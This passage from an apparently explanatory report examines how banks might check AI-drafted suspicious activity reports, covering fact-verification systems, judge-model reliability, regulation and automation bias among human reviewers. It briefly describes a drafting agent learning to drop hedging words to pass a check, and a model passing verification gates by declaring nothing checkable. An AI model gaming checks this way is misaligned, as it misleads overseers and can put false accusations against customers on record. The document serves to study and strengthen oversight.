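The best test of this kind of check uses questions about company filings, such as what a firm's gross margin was. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that splits each answer into statements and sorts them into six types: specific numbers, dates, facts about a person or company, comparisons, references to rules, and calculations. Each type has its own test. For a calculation, the system selects one of 47 formulas, fetches the figures from the filing and calculates the result, allowing a 0.5% difference for rounding.

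Guo and colleagues then use a fairly small language model, which they trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, to classify each statement as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. The system rewrites every statement the evidence does not support and adds a citation to the exact paragraph or table cell.

Guo and colleagues gave every system in one comparison the same retrieved evidence, so that none could do better merely by finding better documents. On FinQA, a set of questions about earnings reports, 11.3% of the statements by GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning were contradicted or unverifiable. With FinGround, the rate was 3.6%, which is 68% lower. Removing FinGround's sorting by type doubled its rate to 7.2%.

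However, GPT-4o answered 75.8% of the questions correctly with this evidence, and FinGround answered 75.1%. The check removed two thirds of the unsupported statements without making the answers more correct. One likely reason is that an answer can quote a real figure that does not answer the question, such as revenue for the wrong year. Similarly, 1.2% of the results from Agand's system contained an invented figure, but only 49.1% of its answers exactly matched the right ones. A bank that measures only how many statements have a source could overestimate how often its reports are right.

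FinGround's detector caught 90% of false statements overall, but only 71% of wrong numbers that were within 5% of the right one. The $9,700 in the bakery draft falls in that range because it is about 3% too high. An exact comparison in code would catch this error every time, provided the software finds the right entries.

The other weakness is that 52% of the detector's false alarms involved hedged language such as "approximately" or "roughly". A good report needs such words. If a bank rewarded its drafting agent for passing a check like this, the agent might learn to leave them out.

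Automatic repair can introduce new errors. Guo and colleagues examined 300 rewritten statements and found that 93.2% were faithful to the source, while 4.1% of rewrites introduced a new error. If such errors are independent, a report with five repairs has a 19% chance of containing at least one. FinGround rewrites the whole answer when three or more statements fail, partly to avoid this. It can also delete faulty statements without replacing them, which seems safer for allegations about a named person. However, working without repair lowered average accuracy on the benchmarks from 71.2% to 63.8%, so a bank that deletes statements needs someone to check for missing information.

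In a four-week pilot at one financial firm, 24 analysts used FinGround for 1,847 questions about 43 filings. Twenty of them rated its practical acceptability at 4 or 5 out of 5. They much preferred citations to a table cell over citations to a paragraph because they could check a cell in seconds. They most valued explanations that directly showed how an answer conflicted with its source, such as $4.2 billion in the source next to $4.8 billion in the answer.

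The analysts reported 27 errors that the system had missed, over half of them in calculations. Guo and colleagues put the miss rate at 3.8%, but this counts only the errors that analysts noticed, and the detector missed about 10% of false statements in the laboratory. Analysts found the tool usable, but the pilot had no comparison group, so it can't show whether their work contained fewer errors.

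### What happens when a model gets its errors back

Software can also send failed statements back to the drafting model with an explanation. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) tested this on credit card recommendations. A conventional program chose the best cards for a customer's spending, and a language model explained the choice. For each statement, the model had to list the evidence, names and numbers it relied on and identify the type of statement.

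Each statement then had to pass four checks. The evidence it cited had to exist, its names had to appear on an approved list, and its numbers had to match the program's output exactly. The evidence also had to be the right kind for the statement. In the bakery case, for example, a statement that the deposits were unusual would have to cite the previous 12 months of activity.

Gupta gave three models the full evidence for 150 cases and one chance to repair their errors:

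| Model | Statements that passed before repair | After repair | Passing statements per explanation before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19.7% | 28.0% | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1% | 41.3% | 4.29 | 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 54.3% | 7.15 | 6.67 |

Repair raised Llama's and Sonnet's pass rates slightly but left their explanations with fewer usable statements. A bank that looked only at the pass rate would not notice this loss. A second repair attempt did not clearly improve Sonnet's results further.

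These figures overstate how often the models wrote something false. All 841 of Sonnet's statements that still failed after repair cited the wrong kind of evidence, and only one also contained a number that did not match. The number gate also rejected "2400.0" when the program's output was "2400.00". In a small study, three people all accepted the values in four statements that the software had rejected mainly for such differences in format. Software should convert amounts and dates to a standard form before comparing them.

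The gates can also pass a false statement, because they check only the declared names and numbers, not the rest of the text. A model could write "Mr Cole, a convicted fraudster, deposited $131,600" and declare only Cole's name and the amount. Both are in the file, so the sentence would pass even if Cole had no conviction. Gupta found a real case in which a statement passed because the model had declared nothing for the software to check. Software therefore has to extract the statements from the finished text rather than rely on the model to declare them.

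A failed draft may need more than new wording. Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, proposes a score that decides whether a system should accept a report, rewrite it or investigate further. It divides statements into grounded ones (G), ungrounded ones (U), contradicted ones (X) and complementary ones (K), which add another perspective without conflicting with the rest. W is the total weight of the statements in a group, and direct observations count for more than inferences:

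S = (W(G) + W(K)) / (W(G) + W(U) + ρ × W(X) + W(K))

By default, the system accepts a report that scores at least 0.80, rewrites one that scores between 0.65 and 0.80, and returns to the investigation if the score is below 0.65. The complementary group could be useful for Cole's explanation, which is consistent with the deposits but doesn't prove anything.

But the score is an average, and ρ cannot exceed 1. A report with nine grounded statements and one contradicted statement of equal weight would therefore score at least 0.90, and the system would accept it even if the contradicted statement was that Cole had a conviction. A bank would need an additional rule that blocks any report containing a false allegation, whatever its score. Kamelhar tested the method on FEVER, a collection of general claims to check against Wikipedia.

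### How reliable are judge models?

Code can recompute an average, but deciding whether a message supports a sentence usually takes a person or a language model. In Guo and colleagues' study, GPT-4o made this kind of judgment on 200 examples and matched the consensus of three financial experts 94.1% of the time. It received each statement with the relevant evidence and had to answer a narrow question.

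Gupta gave the same model, GPT-4o, the much vaguer task of choosing the more useful of two explanations without seeing the evidence. One contained only statements that had passed the gates, and the other was an unchecked explanation by a model that had received only a short summary of the result. GPT-4o judged 150 pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time, and chose whichever text came first in 83% of the 300 judgements. Its preference changed with the order in 66% of the pairs, and the two figures together imply that it chose the first text both times in practically all of those pairs.

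When it chose the same text both times, it usually preferred the unchecked one. The checked text was made by joining the statements that passed the check, so it may simply have read worse. A judge model without the case file may likewise prefer a fluent false report to a clumsy true one. Showing it the two drafts in both orders reveals the position effect, but the judge still lacks the case file.

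A judge can also fail by accepting almost everything. Agand tested a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as a judge, giving it the question, the evidence, the calculation and the claimed answer. Without special training, the model accepted 97.5% of the correct answers but caught only 2.1% of naturally occurring hallucinations (errors that nobody had planted).

Agand then trained the model on financial answers in which software had inserted errors. The software replaced a number with its neighbour in a table, ran a correct calculation on the wrong figures, changed the year in the question, or swapped units and names. After training, the model detected 83.6% of the natural hallucinations but also rejected 18.5% of the sound answers.

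Overall accuracy would make the untrained model, which is useless as a judge, look better than the trained one. If 5% of the statements in a bank's drafts were false, the untrained model would be right about 93% of the time, because it would accept nearly all the true statements, while the trained model would be right about 82% of the time.

The false alarms are also a serious burden. In a draft with 19 true statements and one false one, the trained model would flag between three and four true statements on average and miss the false one about one time in six. An investigator who often finds the flags wrong may start to ignore them.

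Agand also compared the trained model with larger ones on 46 pairs, each containing a sound answer and a sabotaged version of it. The trained model judged both answers correctly in 91.3% of the pairs, compared with 80.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 71.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. But it had been trained on the same kinds of sabotage, and both larger models had to give a verdict in a single token, without reasoning first. The comparison therefore does not show that a small judge is better than a strong current model that can reason before answering.

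A bank can test its judge by taking sound reports, changing one digit or swapping one name in each, and counting how many of the changes the judge catches. Swapped names deserve particular attention because Llama caught none of the roughly eight errors involving units or names, although it did well on most other kinds.

### Writing the draft several times

Some methods look for errors without consulting a source at all. They have the model answer the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree. Semantic entropy, a common measure of this, groups the answers by meaning and calculates

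SE = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If seven drafts give the bakery's average deposit as $9,400 and three give $9,700, the entropy is about 0.61. If all ten give $9,700, it is zero, and the false figure looks completely certain.

Pawar and colleagues tested such methods on 171 summaries of invented financial texts, some of them about money-laundering cases. For 99% of the summaries with hallucinations, all the repeated answers fell into a single group, so semantic entropy could not detect the hallucinations. With GPT-5.4, semantic entropy gave a faulty summary a higher uncertainty score than a faithful one only 49% of the time, no better than chance.

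The models may not have been quite as consistent as this suggests. The method grouped summaries whose numerical representations were similar enough, so two long summaries that differed in only one figure might have been put in the same group. A finer measure, which kept the degree of similarity between answers, ranked the faulty summary as more uncertain 75% of the time with GPT-5.4, but did no better than chance with GPT-4.1 mini.

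The probabilities that a model assigns to its own words can also signal errors, but they ranked GPT-5.4's faulty summaries correctly only 56% of the time. Methods like these are most useful when no source exists. A bank has the case file, so it can compare the $9,700 with the ledger directly. Disagreement between drafts may still help the bank decide which statements to check first.

### Tying each sentence to the detection model

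*SCAFDS* (Uddin, 2026) proposes a different safeguard. The system may write a sentence in a suspicious activity report only if the fact behind it has a high attribution score, which means the fact strongly influenced the fraud detection model. For instance, the system may mention the number of deposits just below $10,000 if that number greatly raised the bakery's risk score.

This rule ties the text to the detector, which may be wrong. Suppose the bank's data wrongly list Norvant as a company with a history of fraud. The error could strongly influence the risk score, so a sentence falsely accusing Norvant of past fraud would pass. Cole's message about the ovens gives a true explanation, but it may not be among the detector's inputs. It would then have no attribution score, and the system would suppress it.

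Uddin reports that 60% of the statements in the generated reports are traceable to a sufficiently high score. This is the average of 30% for facts about transactions, 50% for links between institutions and 100% for patterns over time. The 60% depends largely on where the thresholds were set. The threshold for transactions admits the top 30% of scores by definition, and Uddin acknowledges that the threshold for patterns over time is almost impossible to fail. If the system had suppressed every statement below its threshold, as the design requires, all the remaining statements should have been traceable.

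In the same evaluation, which used synthetic data, only 57.7% of the field values in the reports were correct. Uddin did not compare the system with one that had no attribution rule, so it is unclear whether the rule helped.

Attribution scores can help explain why an alert occurred, which an investigator may want to know. For example, they can support the sentence "the monitoring system flagged the account mainly because of repeated deposits below $10,000". Confirming that the deposits took place requires checking the ledger.

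### Reports that pass every check

Apart from what they leave out, true sentences can mislead by standing next to each other:

> The owner of the bakery is Martin Cole. In 2021 a newspaper reported the fraud conviction of a Martin Cole.

Both sentences match the file, but most readers will conclude that they describe the same man. A check that tests each claim separately will find nothing wrong, so the checker has to consider what a reader would infer from the whole paragraph.

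The bank can catch some omissions by also checking the case file against the draft. For each record in the file, software checks whether the draft uses it or gives a good reason for leaving it out. This would catch the omission of Cole's message, but not of a record that the agent never retrieved.

Checking a draft against the bank's records won't catch errors in the records themselves. If a teller entered a deposit of $8,900 as $9,800, the narrative will repeat the mistake and the check will confirm it. An outdated record can do even more damage. If the bakery's expected cash deposits date from 2019, before it began catering, a statement that its deposits far exceed expectations would match a customer profile that no longer describes the business. Guo and colleagues warn that a "supported" statement is only consistent with its source, and that the source may be wrong. The bank should look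 for a second record of the facts on which the suspicion rests, such as the original deposit slip or a recent tax return.

The hardest case is a report whose facts are all correct but do not justify any suspicion:

> A café deposited $6,000 in cash on a Monday. Its owner was born abroad. The bank considers the activity suspicious.

The ledger confirms the deposit and the profile confirms the owner's birthplace. No record can contradict the last sentence, because it describes the bank's opinion. The check can label it as a judgement, but someone still has to decide whether the facts support it. It helps to count how many other customers fit the same description. If hundreds of cafés deposit their weekend takings on a Monday, the deposit is no reason for suspicion, wherever the owner was born.

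### Accurate statements that do not add up to an explanation

A bank can prevent many false statements by doing the calculations before the language model starts writing. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions*. Language models had to explain which factors had become more or less important over six months in a model that predicts share returns, and to cite evidence for each factual claim.

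When Qwen3-32B received only the raw monthly figures, 69.6% of its claims matched the evidence. The share rose to 90.3% when software had already calculated the changes and trends, and to 99.6% when the software also listed which factors had overtaken others. The equivalent for the bakery would be to give the drafting model the average deposit of $9,400 and the ratio of 5.98, so that it does not have to calculate them from 14 entries.

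Claude Opus 5, acting as a judge model, gave 400 of the resulting texts an average of 4.93 out of 5 for keeping within the evidence but only 2.03 for combining it into a coherent interpretation. Kim and colleagues suggest that the constraints may have made combining the evidence harder, but they did not have the judge rate the texts written from raw figures, which may have been just as disjointed.

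Readers seem to value the missing context. Ten people with an interest in investing compared two versions of these explanations, one of which also described similar periods in the past. They gave that version a higher average rating (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.16), although slightly fewer of its claims matched the evidence. The group was small, none of them were experts, and each person read only four texts.

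The same problem would be more serious in a suspicious activity report, which has to explain why the activity is suspicious. Fourteen deposits, a foreign wire and a missing invoice are separate facts. They become a reason for suspicion when the narrative explains that the deposits were far above the bakery's normal level, that each was just below the threshold, and that nearly the same amount went to Hong Kong the next day. A rule that every sentence must match one record would discourage that explanation. A better rule would let a sentence cite several records and have the software verify the comparison between them as a separate calculation.

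## The human reviewer

The investigator who receives the draft on the bakery has to check the facts and then decide whether they justify a report. Review also gives the bank a named person who is accountable for the outcome.

All of this depends on the investigator carefully checking the agent's work. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead investigators to sign off without a real review.

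### What EU law requires from July 2027

The EU's single anti-money-laundering regulation, Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, applies from 10 July 2027. Its Article 76(5), in the official text on EUR-Lex, allows firms to make decisions by automated processes, including AI, under three conditions:

1. The system may process only data that the firm obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer due diligence.
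2. Some decisions need "meaningful human intervention to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness of such a decision". These are decisions to start, refuse or continue a business relationship, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, and to increase or reduce the due diligence checks on a customer.
3. The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and may challenge it, except in relation to a suspicious activity report.

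The second condition does not mention clearing an alert or filing a report, so Article 76(5) does not appear to require a person to approve either. A bank would need a person's approval to close Cole's account or subject him to closer checks.

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, may fill part of the gap. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Nonnemann writes in *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing* that the new regulation supplements the GDPR rather than replacing it. A decision to report can affect a customer because, under Article 71 of the regulation, a firm must hold back a suspicious transaction until it has filed its report, and may then have to wait three working days in case the financial intelligence unit objects. But a customer who does not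 know about the report is unlikely to bring a claim.

Article 73 also limits the right to an explanation. It prohibits a firm from telling customers that it has assessed their transactions for suspicion or reported them. Suppose an EU bank closes Cole's account because a draft attributed the other Martin Cole's conviction to him. He can ask why and challenge the closure, but the bank may be unable to explain fully without revealing the assessment. The reviewer may then be the only person who both sees the false sentence and can correct it.

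Article 76 does not define "meaningful". According to DLA Piper, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, expects the person involved to have the authority and competence to change the outcome. *Automated decision-making and explainability* (2025), from the legal blog Terms.Law, adds that the person needs time and information, and offers the rule of thumb that regulators will treat a decision as automated if staff usually just click "approve".

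The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, an agent's recommendation to close an account could count as an automated decision even if an employee confirmed it.

The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) published its final guidelines on monitoring customers on 2 December 2026 (Abbott Pugh, 2026, *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes*). The June consultation draft would have required firms to explain to authorities what role their AI tools play, how the tools work and what they produce (CMS, *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*).

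Privacy First (2026), a Dutch foundation that campaigns against financial surveillance, objected that the draft did not require human intervention to be meaningful. It argued that people blindly believe computer output, especially when it fits their preconceptions, and that secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the system. It wants a ban on automated crime detection by private firms. That goes much further than the evidence on reviewers alone would justify, but experiments support its concern about blind belief.

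### What other authorities ask

American regulators are the least specific. FinCEN has no separate rules on AI in this field, according to *What the EU AI Act, FinCEN, FATF, and FCA Say About AI*, an article by the software vendor Sanction Scanner. In a 2018 statement, FinCEN and the banking agencies encouraged banks to innovate responsibly and declined to favour any particular method or technology. A bank's duty to report is the same whether a person or an agent did the work.

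Britain comes closer to requiring a human decision on the report itself. The Money Laundering Regulations 2017 require a firm's nominated officer to consider each internal report in light of the available information and decide whether it gives grounds for suspicion. The regulations do not specify how far the officer may rely on an agent's summary of that information. For automated decisions in general, the test under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is whether there was "meaningful human involvement", and firms must consider how much of the decision came from profiling.

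From 10 December 2026, Australia's Privacy Act requires organisations to disclose in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make or substantially contribute to. Cole could learn from his bank's policy that it uses such a program, but not the program's result in his case. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines that would have financial firms match human oversight to the risk of each use of AI, including generative AI and AI agents.

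None of these texts appears to set a minimum review time per case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. A bank could therefore assign a reviewer to every draft, satisfy an auditor who checks only for a reviewer's name on each approval, and still file reports with most of its agent's mistakes uncorrected.

### How checking turns into approval

The investigator opens the bakery draft and finds clear, orderly prose that already recommends filing. A colleague's rough notes would show where the colleague was unsure, but the agent's invented sentences read as smoothly as its accurate ones, so the investigator can't tell from the prose which ones to check. The investigator also starts by looking for errors in the draft's account rather than working out what happened at the bakery. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring.

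Correcting a draft is also more work than approving it. The investigator has to reopen the ledger and write down reasons, and may miss the day's quota. Managers notice a late case at once but may never hear about a false sentence in a filed report. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of such extra work on 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. People who had to correct the errors they flagged put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions.

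The legal imbalance that encourages defensive filing affects reviewers too. An investigator who overrules a recommendation to file takes a personal risk, while one who agrees takes almost none. Reviewers therefore have more reason to correct an agent that is too lenient than one that is too harsh, which is bad for Cole.

Rare errors are hard to find even for people who are looking for them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search bags for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading a narrative is a different task, but the investigator is also looking for something rare. An investigator who reviews 40 drafts a day would receive two faulty ones a day if the agent's error rate were 5%, and two a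 week if it fell to 1%.

A better AI system can lead reviewers to make worse decisions. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) gave 181 professional recruiters AI recommendations on 44 job applications. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the applications, followed the recommendations more automatically and judged the applicants less accurately than recruiters with a weaker one.

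### Experiments on people who check machines

In the classic experiment on automation bias, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999, *Does automation bias decision-making?*) had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some of them with a highly but not perfectly reliable computer aid. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid gave an instruction that the other instruments showed was wrong, students followed it 65% of the time. In compliance work, the first failure resembles an agent wrongly clearing an alert, and the second resembles an agent drafting a report that accuses the wrong person.

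Fraud analysts have taken part in a few experiments, all with older machine-learning models. Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had analysts review real online payments. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's fraud score, and finally both with an explanation of the score. They were most accurate, and slowest, with the data alone. Adding the score made them faster but less accurate, and adding explanations recovered only some of the lost accuracy.

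This suggests that explanations partly protect analysts from relying on the score. However, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the study in conditions closer to the analysts' real work and found no evidence that the explanations helped. Both experiments used only a handful of analysts, so neither can rule out a modest effect. They are still a reason not to assume that an agent's written reasons will make its reviewer more careful.

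Experience helps, though less than one might hope. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. These are the shares of mammograms they rated correctly:

| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
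| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced group more than half the time, although some of those mammograms may have been hard to rate anyway.

The evidence on language models again comes mostly from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed training in the use of AI. Each doctor worked through six cases with advice from a language model, which they were free to ignore. For one group, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with sound advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

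These doctors had strong professional reasons to be careful and had just learned about the technology's limits. A bank that relies on an annual training module should expect its reviewers to be less alert than the doctors were. The same experiment would be easy to run with compliance investigators and drafted suspicious activity reports, since a bank already has the drafts, files and staff.

### The arithmetic of review

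Let e be the share of drafts that contain a serious error and c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. The share of filed reports that still contain one is then

residual error = e × (1 − c)

The following figures are purely illustrative:

| Drafts with an error | Errors caught | Filed reports with an error | Per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 1% | 10 |
| 5% | 30% | 3.5% | 35 |
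| 2.5% | 30% | 1.75% | 17.5 |
| 1.4% | 30% | about 1% | about 10 |

The second row has three and a half times as many faulty reports as the first, although the agent is the same. In the third row, the bank buys an agent that makes half as many errors, but its reviewers relax as a result, and the bank files more faulty reports than in the first row. To compensate for a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 30%, the agent would have to make about 70% fewer errors.

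The formula also assumes that reviewers never add errors to a sound draft. If they catch 80% of the errors but add one to 1% of the sound drafts, about 20 of 1,000 reports will be faulty instead of 10. For example, an investigator tidying up a sentence might delete the words showing that the explanation about the ovens came from Cole.

The catch rate depends partly on how much time the reviewer has for each draft. A reviewer with 40 drafts in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, assuming no breaks or meetings. In the TikTok Pay test, experts spent 12 minutes just comparing a user with a watchlist entry. FinCEN estimates that reviewing a case that might lead to a new report takes 20 minutes.

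Suppose a draft contains 20 statements and it takes 30 seconds to compare each with its source. The comparisons take 10 minutes, which leaves the reviewer two minutes to read the records that the draft does not cite, look for missing ones, and decide whether to report someone to the authorities. A reviewer under that pressure will probably check a few figures and trust the rest. At 20 minutes per case, the reviewer would have 10 minutes left after the comparisons but could finish only 24 cases a day.

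A bank that expects an agent to cut investigations from hours to minutes has to decide how much of the time saved to use for human review. The figures vendors advertise usually do not reflect this decision.

### Alerts that no person sees

Many banks would have people review only the cases that the agent escalates. Suppose 100 of 10,000 alerts are true cases. The agent escalates 1,000 alerts, including 80 of the true cases, and clears the other 9,000, including the remaining 20. Reviewers who judge every escalation correctly will protect the 920 innocent customers whom the agent escalated, but they won't lower the miss rate, because they never see the 20 true cases that the agent cleared.

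In the sanctions test in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, each model cleared roughly 2% of the people on the sanctions list, and a second-level investigator would never have seen those cases.

EU rules may not close this gap. According to CMS, AMLA's June draft would have let firms close alerts automatically only if the automated analysis found no sign of suspicious activity. An alert would also meet this condition if the analysis had missed the suspicious activity, so the condition would not prevent firms from closing it automatically.

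Having a person read every cleared alert would defeat the purpose of using the agent. At 40 alerts a day, one reviewer would need 225 working days to read all 9,000. At the hypothetical $50 per review used earlier, the reviews would cost $450,000. That is $22,500 for each of the 20 misses found, more than the assumed $10,000 cost of a miss.

A random sample is cheaper but finds few of the missed cases. A sample of 5%, or 450 alerts, would contain one of the 20 on average, and would have more than a one-in-three chance of containing none. Its main use is to estimate how often the agent is wrong. To find missed cases, the bank should also review alerts with a known weakness, such as those a model cleared because the name looked different, or those where the agent did not open all of the customer's accounts. If one in 150 of these were a true case, finding each one would cost $7,500, and the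 review would pay for itself.

A reviewer can only do this if the bank has recorded why it cleared the alert. Article 77 of the EU regulation requires firms to keep their assessment of a suspicion for five years, including the information they considered, whether or not they file a report. It is less clear whether a decision by software to close an alert at the first level counts as such an assessment. US institutions are free to leave such decisions undocumented, but one that lets an agent clear alerts would be unwise to do so.

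### What makes review work better

A reviewer can examine the evidence and record a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this design and two others with 199 participants. One of the others made people wait for the AI's advice, and the other made them ask for it. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation. The designs that worked best were also the ones people disliked most, so a bank that chooses its review screen based on staff preference may choose a less effective one.

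In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it. The extra step did not make them slower overall. Deciding first therefore makes reviewers more independent, but this improves decisions only if the reviewer is often right when the agent is wrong.

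In the bakery case, the investigator would first see the deposits, the previous year's activity, the wire and Cole's message, then choose to clear or escalate and write one sentence of reasons. The draft narrative would appear only after that. The bank has to hide the whole narrative because its wording reveals the recommendation. But if the agent also chose which records to display, the investigator's first decision is still not fully independent.

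**Planted errors.** Airports project images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert. A bank could similarly put a wrong amount or a swapped name into a few sound drafts and tell reviewers immediately whether they caught it. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) reports that most attempts to stop people from missing rare targets failed. Short retraining sessions with many targets and full feedback did help, and people remained more willing to report a target when targets became rare again.

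The bank can also use planted errors to measure the catch rate. If reviewers find 30 of 100, the bank can estimate c at 30%, though this is probably too high if the planted errors are more obvious than real ones. The test should also include omissions, such as a draft without Cole's explanation. The bank must keep the altered drafts out of the filing system, since a planted accusation that reviewers missed would otherwise end up in a police database.

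*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Sunnie Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested what helps people judge a language model's answers to factual questions. In an experiment with 308 participants, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or when the explanation was visibly inconsistent. The finding about sources fits the experience of the analysts who tried FinGround and preferred citations that point to an exact table cell.

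A bank should therefore show its reviewers each ledger entry next to the sentence that cites it, and be wary of adding a paragraph in which the agent argues for its conclusion. Sources can also mislead reviewers. If the sentence "Mr Cole has a 2021 fraud conviction" links to a genuine news article, it looks well supported, but the article may be about a different Martin Cole, so the reviewer needs to open it and check.

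**Limits on throughput.** The accuracy of the fraud analysts who worked slowly from the data alone suggests that limiting throughput might help, but they also saw different information from the others, so the extra time may not explain their accuracy. After reports that overworked medical laboratories had missed cancers, US rules limited technicians to 100 cervical smear slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work. The rules also prohibit using the maximum as a performance target. A bank could adopt a similar limit, set much lower, and the same ban on treating it as a target.

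Giving the reviewer sources is the easiest of these measures to recommend, because the evidence for it comes from language model output and it saves the reviewer time. Having the reviewer decide before seeing the model's answer takes more time and is better reserved for cases with serious consequences, such as closing an account, plus a random share of the rest. Planting errors is worthwhile even if it doesn't make reviewers more attentive, because without it the bank doesn't know what share of errors they catch.

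### The case for less review

People also write bad reports. Alpine's narratives were boilerplate long before banks had language models, and a tired investigator can swap two names or copy an old phrase as easily as an agent can. A fair evaluation compares reviewed drafts with what the same department would have produced without the agent. If unaided investigators made serious errors in 6% of their reports, an agent with a 5% error rate would still be an improvement even if the reviewer caught only 30% of its errors, because 3.5% of the final reports would contain one. Few banks seem to know their unaided investigators' error rate.

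Adding a person does not always improve a decision either. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two did alone, and the losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

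A bank should therefore let software compare dates and add up deposits without asking a person to approve each result. But an agent's errors are more alike than those of a department of people. When 50 investigators each have their own bad habits, a customer's treatment depends partly on who handles the case. An agent that habitually treats informal transfers as suspicious may make the same mistake with every customer who uses them to send money home, and a low average error rate can hide this pattern. Reviewers who see the same reasoning every day may also come to regard it as normal.

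Investigators add most when they can get information the agent doesn't have. They can phone Cole and ask for the oven invoice, or call the supplier. Abbott Pugh notes that under AMLA's final guidelines, a customer's statement alone is not enough where a firm has to verify information. A reviewer at an EU bank therefore could not simply accept the story about the ovens. But a reviewer with 12 minutes per case will seldom make either call.

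## How cheaper drafting changes the number and value of reports

A reviewer who has 12 minutes and no oven invoice can always file a report on the bakery. The bank has then done its duty if Martin Cole is laundering money, and has only lost some staff time if he isn't. Defensive filing of this kind is a sensible response to rules that penalize banks for failing to report but hardly ever for reporting needlessly.

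The labour of writing a report has held this back. A drafting agent removes much of that labour, which lowers the bank's cost of a false alarm without reducing the harm to the customer. With the invented prices from the earlier single-alert example, cutting that cost from $50 to $5 would lower the threshold for escalation from a 0.5% probability of wrongdoing to 0.05%.

US regulators have confirmed that banks do not have to document a decision not to report a customer, although doing so had become an unofficial requirement, according to Mondaq. This removes one incentive to file, because a bank with a drafting agent might have found it quicker to write a report than to explain why it had not filed one.

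### Why higher fines can leave the authorities knowing less

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006), the standard analysis of defensive filing, compares banks to the boy in the fable, whose alarms became worthless because he raised them too often. The model has one bank, one authority and one transaction, which is money laundering with probability α.

The bank can pay m to monitor the transaction. If it does, it receives a high or low signal that is correct with probability δ. It can then pay c to file a report. The authority sees whether the bank filed a report but not the signal, and decides how hard to investigate. Its effort determines the probability that it uncovers the truth, which is I₁ for a reported transaction and I₀ for an unreported one. It fines the bank F only if it successfully prosecutes laundering that the bank did not report.

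Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose 10% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 transactions, the bank would see:

| Signal | Laundering | Legal | Share that is laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 180 | 30.8% |
| Low | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |

Monitoring costs $20 per transaction, a report costs $100 and the fine for failing to report laundering is $30,000. The authority finds out whether laundering occurred in 57% of reported transactions and 5% of unreported ones. A transaction with a high signal has a 30.8% chance of being laundering, so the bank's expected fine for not reporting it is 30.8% × 5% × $30,000, or about $460, and the bank pays $100 to report it. The expected fine for not reporting a low signal is only about $41, so the bank doesn't report it. A reported transaction is therefore about 11 times as likely to be laundering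 as an unreported one, which makes the reports informative.

If an agent cuts the cost of a report to $10, the $41 expected fine on a low signal exceeds the cost of reporting, so the bank reports all 1,000 transactions. The authority learns nothing from the reports, so the best it can do is investigate every transaction equally.

In this example, it uncovers the truth about 185 of the 1,000 transactions either way. With selective reporting, those 185 include 46.5% of the laundering. When the bank reports everything, they include 18.5%, the same as if it had reported nothing. Society is then worse off than with no fines, because the bank has paid for monitoring and reports that help nobody.

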